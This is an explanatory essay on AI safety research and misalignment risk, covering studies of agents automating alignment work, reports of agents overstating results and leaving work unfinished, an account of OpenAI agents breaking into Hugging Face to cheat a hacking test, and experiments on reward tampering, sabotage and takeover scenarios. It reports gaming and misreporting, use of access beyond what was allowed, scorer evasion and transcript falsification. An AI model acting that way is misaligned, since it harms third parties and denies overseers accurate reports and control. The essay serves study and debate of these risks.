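Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the people could not test their ideas and revise them, while the agents had about 150 attempts at each failure. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also favours the agents. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people should choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. In a fairer comparison, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and the human ideas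 made no clear difference.

A smaller trial came closer to the situation Bowkis and colleagues worry about, in which one AI system works on a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished model scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet had been working to raise the model's score on that audit. The result doesn't show how the model would behave in situations the audit leaves out.

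The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it used training data that imitated a test's format, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer (some attempts fell into more than one category). None became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cheating, and it may miss tricks that it would classify as reasonable.

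### Why this work is comparatively safe to automate

Chen and colleagues call their task comparatively safe to automate and cite Bowkis and colleagues to explain why. When research is hard to check, an agent's mistake can go uncorrected because the people judging it share the mistake or can't see it. The August study measures whether a training method works with a benchmark (a standard test with a fixed scoring method), so a persuasive write-up can't make a bad method score well.

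That is a good reason to start with such tasks, but a person still has to judge whether a benchmark measures deception or something that resembles it. AI models also graded some of the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the Petri audits of the small models. An error in its judgement could reward the wrong behaviour, as Kenton and colleagues saw in mathematics.

Some failures will have no benchmark, and so no score for a research agent to improve, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues list both as problems for future work. A safety assessment of a new system has to consider both kinds of failure.

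### Choosing between research proposals

Deciding what to study is a judgement of this kind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose between two AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Estimated agreement between the experts was only 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% after discussion among researchers who felt strongly about their choice. The team then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the models' scores could plausibly have come from guessing.

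Both numbers are imprecise. The margin of error for a model's score is about ten points each way. Only 50 of the 92 pairs had a further researcher who had scored both proposals, so the human estimate often combined one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. On those 50 pairs, agreement was 83%. Fable also did better, at 69%, on a set of 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions.

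A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had much chance to think. By the commenter's estimate, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable did little reasoning and could not search the web. Both models and researchers might have done better if they could have done research or discussed the proposals.

AI systems that do well on other tasks do not always do well at alignment research. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored close to chance in the experiment by Baig and colleagues.

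Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, because a model with better judgement than the experts would score lower whenever it disagreed with them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead had six models read the research literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals often matched the published work in topic and general method, but rarely in specific approach.

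Experts also reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI, because the models might have found good ideas that people had overlooked. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation, where they were nearly as good, and were furthest behind in expected chance of success, where they were much worse. This pattern is what slop looks like in research. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst.

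### Two rejected papers

In July, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents tried to answer the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference paper.

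The agents had six days, computing time, web access and $3,000 to spend on AI models, according to R&D World. They did all the engineering without help, but reviewers rejected both papers by a wide margin, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and criticized weak experiments and conclusions that the evidence didn't support. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in the same ways.

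The researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong, according to AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter where they summarised the study. One recurring problem was the agents' poor judgement about what makes research worth publishing. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been hard to satisfy because they had already answered the questions in their own way, but scores that low are unlikely to be just a matter of taste.

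### Work that looks successful

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt described AI agents whose work looked much better than it was. He worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects, and found that the models often exaggerated their results, played down problems and stopped before they had finished. He calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to make work look successful whether or not it is.

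In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a new design. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running the new code. In its report, the agent described this as a way to stay compatible with older software. Greenblatt had to ask directly whether it had carried out the conversion before it said that it had not.

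Asking a second AI to review the work helped, but not reliably. Some reports convinced reviewers that an agent had succeeded when it had cheated, occasionally even after Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. In another project, he had several agents work separately on raising a score and asked another model to combine their methods, one of which was blatant cheating. The model's summary did not make this clear, so Greenblatt wasted time improving a worthless method. When asked, the model identified the cheating at once.

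He also found that a reviewer's opinion of an agent's work could be a poor guide to how much progress the agent had made, partly because agents that cheated made less progress but wrote more impressive reports. A company that used such reviews to choose among a thousand studies would therefore tend to pick the misleading ones.

Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for looking successful on tasks that graders couldn't check properly, and that this taught them a collection of bad habits. He doesn't think they were following a hidden plan, though he argues that a stronger form of the tendency could lead to a takeover. He expects the tendency to harm safety research more than other AI research, because so much safety work is hard to check.

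This is one expert's experience, not a controlled study. Greenblatt was pushing the models to their limits, often without supervision, and he says that people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming should see far fewer problems. He also admits he couldn't always tell whether a problem came from a bad motive or a lack of ability.

### Forecasts and newer models

For tasks like his own, adjusted for what newer models can do, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to getting useful work from AI. He gave about a 45% chance that it would have almost disappeared by then. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts themselves often disagree.

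By December, the evidence was mixed, and some models seemed to cheat much less than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety test of how often models take forbidden or dishonest shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75%, and Grok 78%. Opus 5.5 was also the model that never cheated in Vaid's experiments with teams of agents, so at least one company appears to have made real progress in reducing the kinds of cheating that researchers can measure.

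Newer models do not always report their work more honestly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in OpenAI's own tests, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when describing their work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but it closely resembles Greenblatt's.

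Anthropic's newest models also have trouble with judgement. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the company's finding, from biology exercises, that Claude Mythos 5.2 makes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model, for example, cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work. Human experts noticed these errors, but a busy reader could easily miss them.

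Good results in a company's tests are also weaker evidence than they used to be. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says more generally that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### From research tasks to a safety assessment

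These studies examined parts of alignment research, such as improving a score, choosing a project or writing up an experiment. None had AI write a full safety assessment and then tested whether a careful team would accept a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends on how well AI can combine many such parts, and on whether people would notice if it combined them badly.

It is somewhat reassuring that the rejected papers didn't mislead expert reviewers. But the reviewers had worked on the same question for a long time and knew what a good answer looked like. A safety team assessing a new kind of system would have no finished paper of its own to compare with the AI's.

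In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute tests models for deliberate sabotage. It simulates the conditions inside an AI company to see how models behave when they help with safety research. Such tests can help detect scheming, but a model could pass them and still produce slop.

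## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and nothing suggests that they were seeking power at the start. The case therefore helps show whether an AI failure that begins without power-seeking will stay that way.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators working for METR, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The outside investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought.

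### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well AI can hack. Each agent receives a program with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents that it intended to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on a very persistent research model that the company did not plan to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on a shared service, and other agents soon answered. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages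 and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness, so they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, and an agent could have passed by handing in the flag.

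### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack. Many were looking for records of earlier runs of the test, which might be on the company's servers and might reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

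| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions but agrees that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

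Many agents also took risks for each other. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the others information. One agent that believed it had already spoiled its chances reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A few refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request private data, and dropped the idea when one of the others objected that this would be manipulating a person. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

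The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The team had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about, and once failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that nobody should call such a report independent. This is a fair complaint about the questions OpenAI left out, such as whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, but it is less damaging to the findings about motive, since the investigators could read the agents' reasoning and say that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

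### The damage and the lawsuit

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and the harm was far short of a catastrophe.

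Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what the agent's activity meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company believes the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

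OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all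 of these were cyberattacks. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The court has not yet ruled.

### Whether this was power-seeking

Much of what the agents did fits the definition of power-seeking. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample sought shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI found that some had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and information that might help the "collective". Unlike the faulty power-grid system in Carlsmith's example, the agents broke into other computers, although their only goal was to pass a test.

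Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep running secretly inside an AI company, where they could then recruit newer models, weaken monitoring and gradually gain control of the company's AI development. The 50% figure is a personal impression, and the later steps depend on companies and governments handing over a lot of work to systems they have failed to check.

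A more reassuring reading is that the agents' aim stayed narrow. An agent that had organised much of the research into cheating seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when others found no link between its servers and the test. One agent had a key that would have let it delete servers, but chose not to. The agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts, with some success in small trials, but their stated purpose was to fool the scorer. They made little effort to hide from people, whereas a group planning a takeover would presumably have tried to.

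The claim that the agents' aim ended with the task is harder to defend. Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, but largely because many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The later intrusion into OpenAI's network continued until the company began shutting down the tests.

The test encouraged break-ins, because the agents' task was to hack and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. OpenAI later found that giving a model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That is good news for ordinary users, but companies also need to test what their models can do without those protections.

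The agents' conduct was power-seeking even though their motive was narrow. The motive matters mainly for prevention, because an agent that only wants to pass a test should have no reason to attack anyone if it can pass honestly.

### From good scores to taking control

Motives like these belong to a family that Alex Mallen calls fitness-seeking, which centres on doing well in training and evaluations. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen argues that fitness-seeking systems are safer than schemers. Their wants are usually easy to satisfy. Each copy cares about its own score, so it has little reason to join a conspiracy and might report another copy for a reward. Such systems also tend to misbehave early and visibly, because waiting years for an opportunity wouldn't raise their current score.

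The Hugging Face agents were visible in hindsight, and OpenAI could easily have given them a pass. But they weren't selfish in the way Mallen describes. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and believes the habit spread to agents meant to work alone.

Mallen also describes how fitness-seeking could lead to humans losing control. One copy might adopt a more ambitious goal, perhaps while struggling with an impossible task, and pass it to others through messages or shared memory. Long-term goals may spread more easily than a wish for a high score now, because they give a system a reason to recruit others. A person or another AI could also promise agents high scores in return for help taking power. If an AI became capable enough, taking control might be its surest way to get the score it wanted.

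To illustrate the last of these, suppose an agent cares only about getting a good score. It can follow the rules or try to seize control of whatever sets the score. If it tries to seize control and fails, it gets nothing.

| | Chance of a good score by following the rules | Chance by seizing control | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 90% | 1% | Follow the rules |
| Impossible task | 0% | 1% | Seize control |
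| Ordinary task, much more capable agent | 90% | 95% | Seize control |
| The same, with a good score almost guaranteed | 99.9% | 95% | Follow the rules |

An agent with modest wants is safe only while following the rules is more likely to get it what it wants than breaking them. An impossible task removes that protection, because the agent can't succeed by following the rules and even a tiny chance of seizing control is better than none. Mallen suggests guaranteeing fitness-seeking systems most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate, but warns that this won't work indefinitely and could make them less useful. The agents that refused to join the attack showed that real agents also care about other things.

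Longer tasks could make the problem worse, according to an appendix that Mallen mostly wrote for Greenblatt's essay on apparent-success-seeking. Companies have a commercial reason to train AI on real projects, partly to fix the sloppiness that Greenblatt complained about. Redwood Research argues that on a project lasting months, the reward may depend on whether anyone ever notices a fault. A system could learn to care about looking successful over longer and longer periods, and to tamper with anything that might later change how its work is judged, including the code used in its own training. If it became capable enough, it might prevent people from ever changing that judgment.

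Nobody has observed that last step, but the incident gives some support to the idea that more effort increases the risk. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned longer.

### Careless conspirators

Careless agents might also be bad at taking over. A takeover involves a lot of work that is hard to check, such as deciding whom to trust, and agents that do such work badly in a research project would probably do it badly in a takeover too.

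The Hugging Face agents were often disorganised. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody replied. Several apparently crashed themselves in experiments. They had never needed a general way to fool the scorer, and by 13 July they still did not have one.

But the break-in succeeded anyway, because only one agent had to find a way in and tell the rest. If each of 700 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

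1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Hacking also gives quick feedback, so carelessness is less of a handicap there.

A plan is harder to keep secret when more agents know about it. If each of the 700 had a 1% chance of giving the plan away, at least one almost certainly would. This is the best version of the objection, but it assumes that people are watching. The agents had been writing to each other on OpenAI's own systems for nearly 11 days before a security alert led the company to investigate.

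### Experiments on whether small faults spread

An agent that learns in training to flatter or cheat in small ways might also become more likely to do something worse. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, at first by agreeing with a user's political views and later in ways such as changing a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never been trained to change.

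The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%). In seven of those, it also altered a test to hide what it had done. A comparison model without the training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop the milder misbehaviour made tampering less common but didn't eliminate it.

The tasks were artificial, and the model is now very old. The rate was also low, but at 0.14%, a group of 1,200 agents with one opportunity each would include one or two that tampered. If those agents could share their method, as the agents in July did, one or two might be enough for the tampering to spread.

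A stronger experiment followed in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were easy to cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

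The likely explanation is that models learn from human writing that cheating goes with other bad behaviour, so a model that learns to cheat may come to act like someone who would also lie or sabotage. To weaken this association, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. With a one-line change to the instructions, the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did making the safety training more varied.

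*School of Reward Hacks*, published in 2025 by Mia Taylor and colleagues, found a similar effect without reinforcement learning. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate about a thousand examples of mostly harmless cheating, such as exploiting a crude marking scheme for a piece of writing. The model then cheated on new tasks, and sometimes gave users harmful advice or tried to avoid being shut down.

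The evidence from the 2026 incident is less controlled but comes from a much more capable system. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating, including searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the model's tools, had become more common as training continued. Unauthorised communication between agents rose too. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things in July. OpenAI had no comparison model trained without those rewards, so it can't say how much difference they made.

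Inoculation prompting might not have prevented the break-in. In MacDiarmid's experiment, it stopped cheating from leading to other misbehaviour but did not stop the cheating itself, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat. Greenblatt wrote in April that inoculation prompting and similar techniques had not eliminated the apparent-success-seeking he saw in Claude models. Redwood Research says the technique works less well on real projects because developers often can't rerun the same project with the new instructions.

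OpenAI is therefore also trying to reduce the cheating directly. It is expanding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and is developing exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. In the example with invented numbers, the expanded training would let an agent with an impossible task score well without seizing control of anything. It would help less with faults that the graders can't detect.

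## Whether less power-seeking means less total risk

If the sceptics are right that drifting AI systems will become flattering, careless or erratic rather than seek power, total risk should fall, because an AI that works against people is more dangerous than one that does bad work. But the reduction could be small, depending on how much harm the bad work does and how people behave once they stop worrying about a takeover.

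### How the failures compare

| | Power-seeking AI | Erratic agents | Flattering advisers | Slop in safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people notice the failure? | Not if the AI hides it well | Usually, though sometimes only after weeks | They notice crude flattery, but may miss agreement with a plan that sounds sensible | Often not until they have relied on the work |
| Do the errors share a cause? | Yes, the AI's goal | Sometimes, such as a faulty update | Yes, training for approval | Often, such as a false assumption behind many studies |
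| Does anything work against correction? | The AI itself | Very little | Users who enjoy the flattery | Pressure to release the next model |
| Can people undo the harm? | Not after a successful takeover | Usually, if they have backups | They can restore an older model, but can't reverse every decision it influenced | Only until they deploy a dangerous system |
| What helps most? | Limited access, monitoring and tests for scheming | Backups, permissions and gradual releases, with voting where errors are random | Rewards for accuracy and tests for sycophancy | Checks that rest on different assumptions, and time to carry them out |

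Real cases don't always fit in a single column. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them, but they made little effort to hide from people.

A power-seeking AI is worse mainly because it hides and, as Carlsmith noted, resists attempts to repair the damage. It could alter the logs or behave well until engineers stopped looking. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF, imagines automated systems failing one after another during a war or a serious cyberattack. At first the damage might look like any other breakdown of a complicated system, but afterwards people would share the world with capable systems that seek influence, and probably couldn't get rid of them.

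Slop is also harder to deal with because it involves no hostile act. A monitor can watch for an agent that copies itself, switches off a log or opens a file without permission, but an agent that writes a weak safety assessment does none of these things. The people who asked for the assessment are pleased to have it, so nobody complains or investigates.

Catching an AI scheming once might also lead a company to change its plans, whereas a company that receives another poor report might just ask for a better one. Redwood Research warns that even visible score-chasing may never seem incriminating enough for developers to stop and fix the cause.

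People may defend a flattering AI system against removal, even if the system does nothing to resist it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then quickly restored it for paying customers after many of them protested. Their reasons varied, and some just preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

Better grading might improve an agent's research, whereas limiting its access doesn't. Redwood Research suggests that an AI that seeks good grades would adapt quickly to a new grading scheme, because it would only have to learn what now earns a good grade. Developers might be able to explain the scheme in the AI's instructions, provided they had been honest about such things before. Copies of this kind of AI should also be better monitors than copies of a schemer, since each copy cares mainly about its own reward.

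Neither idea helps much with the hardest parts of safety research, where nobody has a good way to grade the work and a monitor would find no misconduct to report.

### Adding up the risk

Let P be the chance that a power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe, and N the chance that an AI with some other kind of drift causes one. If new evidence moves a probability m from power-seeking to other drift, total risk falls by:

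m × P − m × N = m(P − N)

For equally capable systems P is very likely larger than N, so the sceptics' evidence, if it holds up, is good news. An example with invented numbers shows how good. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI seeks power, a 30% chance that it drifts in some other way and a 50% chance that it does neither. Let P be 40% and N be 4%. Total risk is then:

0.20 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.04 = 9.2%

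Now suppose the evidence moves 15 percentage points from power-seeking to other drift:

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.04 = 3.8%

Risk has fallen by 5.4 points, which is 0.15 × (0.40 − 0.04).

However, people who no longer fear a takeover might give AI more access and check its work less. Suppose this multiplies N by k. The gain becomes m(P − kN), which vanishes when:

k = P ÷ N = 0.40 ÷ 0.04 = 10

A tenfold rise sounds unlikely, but that formula counts only the 15 points that moved. Freer deployment would also affect the 30% of cases in which people already expected other drift. If the formula includes those cases, the gain disappears at a much lower value of k.

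| | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 9.2% |
| After it, with no change in deployment | 3.8% |
| After it, with N doubled | 5.6% |
| After it, with N four times as high | 9.2% |
| After it, with N ten times as high | 20% |

Companies that relaxed their precautions would also be less protected against the remaining power-seeking systems. If P and N both rose by a factor of about 2.4, the gain would be cancelled, because 9.2 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 2.4.

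Nobody seems to have measured k for AI. Road safety researchers have studied the same effect, with mixed results. In a Munich experiment in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, apparently because drivers with the new brakes took less care. But seat belts have saved many lives, even if some drivers go a little faster when they wear one. So reassurance can cancel all of a safety gain, but often it cancels only part.

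N can also rise for reasons other than reassurance. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* points out that people still check much of AI's output, especially where mistakes would be serious, and usually limit what it can do. As AI improves, companies will probably let it work unsupervised on a huge scale because that is productive, which would raise N even if everyone still feared a takeover.

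The sceptics' argument could even push k below 1. titotal, who thinks lazy AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity, still warns against putting it in charge of governments and weapons. If companies heeded this warning and moved some of their effort from catching schemers to backups, tests for sycophancy and independent checks, N might fall. But companies could also use the reassuring half of the argument as an excuse not to do this work.

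### A later system that does seek power

In the formula, N is the risk from AI that doesn't seek power, but some of that risk may come from a successor that does. Wentworth and Bowkis and colleagues argue that careless AI could help a company approve a more capable system that then causes a disaster.

N therefore has two parts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI with some other kind of drift has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe directly, through an accident or bad advice. Suppose also that it has a 20% chance of leading the company to approve a successor without a sound reason, that such a successor has a 30% chance of seeking power, and that a power-seeking successor has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. For simplicity, ignore the small chance that both happen. Then:

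N = 1% + 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 1% + 3% = 4%

Three-quarters of this risk comes from the chance that the AI's successor seeks power. If that chance were 80%, N would be 9%. N would fall to 1% only if no successor ever sought power. The sceptics' argument would remove this part of the risk only if drift stayed harmless at every level of capability, including levels that nobody has been able to study.

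In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano points out that an AI that wanted influence would do well in training, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Many goals could lead an AI to behave like this, while only a narrow range match what its developers intended. But he adds that training improves an AI gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough for a desire for influence to help its score. He didn't know which would happen more often, but thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear unless developers prevented it.

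Attempts to remove careless behaviour could make matters worse. A company that punishes all the cheating it finds may end up with an AI that doesn't cheat, or with one that cheats only where nobody checks. Redwood Research argues that repeated rounds of such punishment favour patient systems that care about being deployed, because they have a reason to look good to developers for as long as necessary. If so, drift that looks harmless in one generation of AI would help lead to scheming in the next.

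The delay could also cause the danger to arrive at a worse time. Redwood Research has made rough guesses about misaligned AI at companies that take no special precautions against hidden misalignment.

| What the AI can do | Risk, expressed as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Make AI research three times as fast | 0.25% |
| Make AI research ten times as fast | 5% |
| Just manage all AI research without people | 25% |

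These figures combine the chance that the AI is misaligned with the damage it could do if it were, and Redwood Research stresses how uncertain they are. But if risk rises even roughly this steeply, a power-seeking AI that appears two generations later than expected will be much harder to contain.

A delay would still be useful if people used the time well. Redwood Research notes that sloppy early AI could even help, if safety depends mainly on human researchers having more time. But sloppiness will probably slow safety research more than it slows the development of more capable AI, because progress in capabilities is easier to check.

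*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out Christiano's 2023 estimates, which put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. That total includes a 7% chance that the AI people build doesn't take over, but builds smarter AI that leads to a takeover later. So nearly a third of the estimated takeover risk comes from systems built by AI rather than by people. Christiano didn't say how much of the 7% would be due to slop, and he regarded all his figures as rough guesses.

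### Losing control when no AI seeks it

Some researchers think that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI ever sought power. The scenario in the first half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* requires only that AI become very good at achieving whatever people can measure. For example, trial and error is a good way to learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but a poor way to help him work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help has worked. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not.

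He gives the example of a police force that relies on AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. At first the AI does this by preventing crime, but eventually it hides its failures and discourages complaints because that works better. Similarly, investors might believe that their money was changing the world when their advisers had only learned to make them believe it.

For a while people would spot such problems and improve the measures. As society became more complicated, they would need AI to do this too, and that AI would also aim at something easy to measure. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they would be getting richer and any country that held back would fall behind its rivals. Eventually people would lose the ability to change course.

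*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that this scenario is likely enough to worry about, though its author doesn't claim a decisive objection. Companies and governments have always pursued easily measured targets, after all, and have usually limited the damage. The scenario requires AI to widen the gap between those targets and what people want faster than people can learn to close it.

In the LessWrong discussion of Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that such a world would not last. He argued that if AI were fairly well aligned, people would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do that, AI would end up controlling the armed forces and everything else. Christiano agreed that a takeover by robots would follow, perhaps about a year later. He focused on the earlier period because he thought it was the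 last chance to prevent the takeover. By his account, this scenario may begin without power-seeking but would soon involve it.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described a related danger, which he calls a production web. As *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) summarises it, competing companies automate more and more of their work until their systems trade mostly with one another. Each system seems acceptable when a company installs it, and no single system betrays anyone. But business becomes too fast and obscure for governments to regulate, and the economy gradually stops serving human needs.

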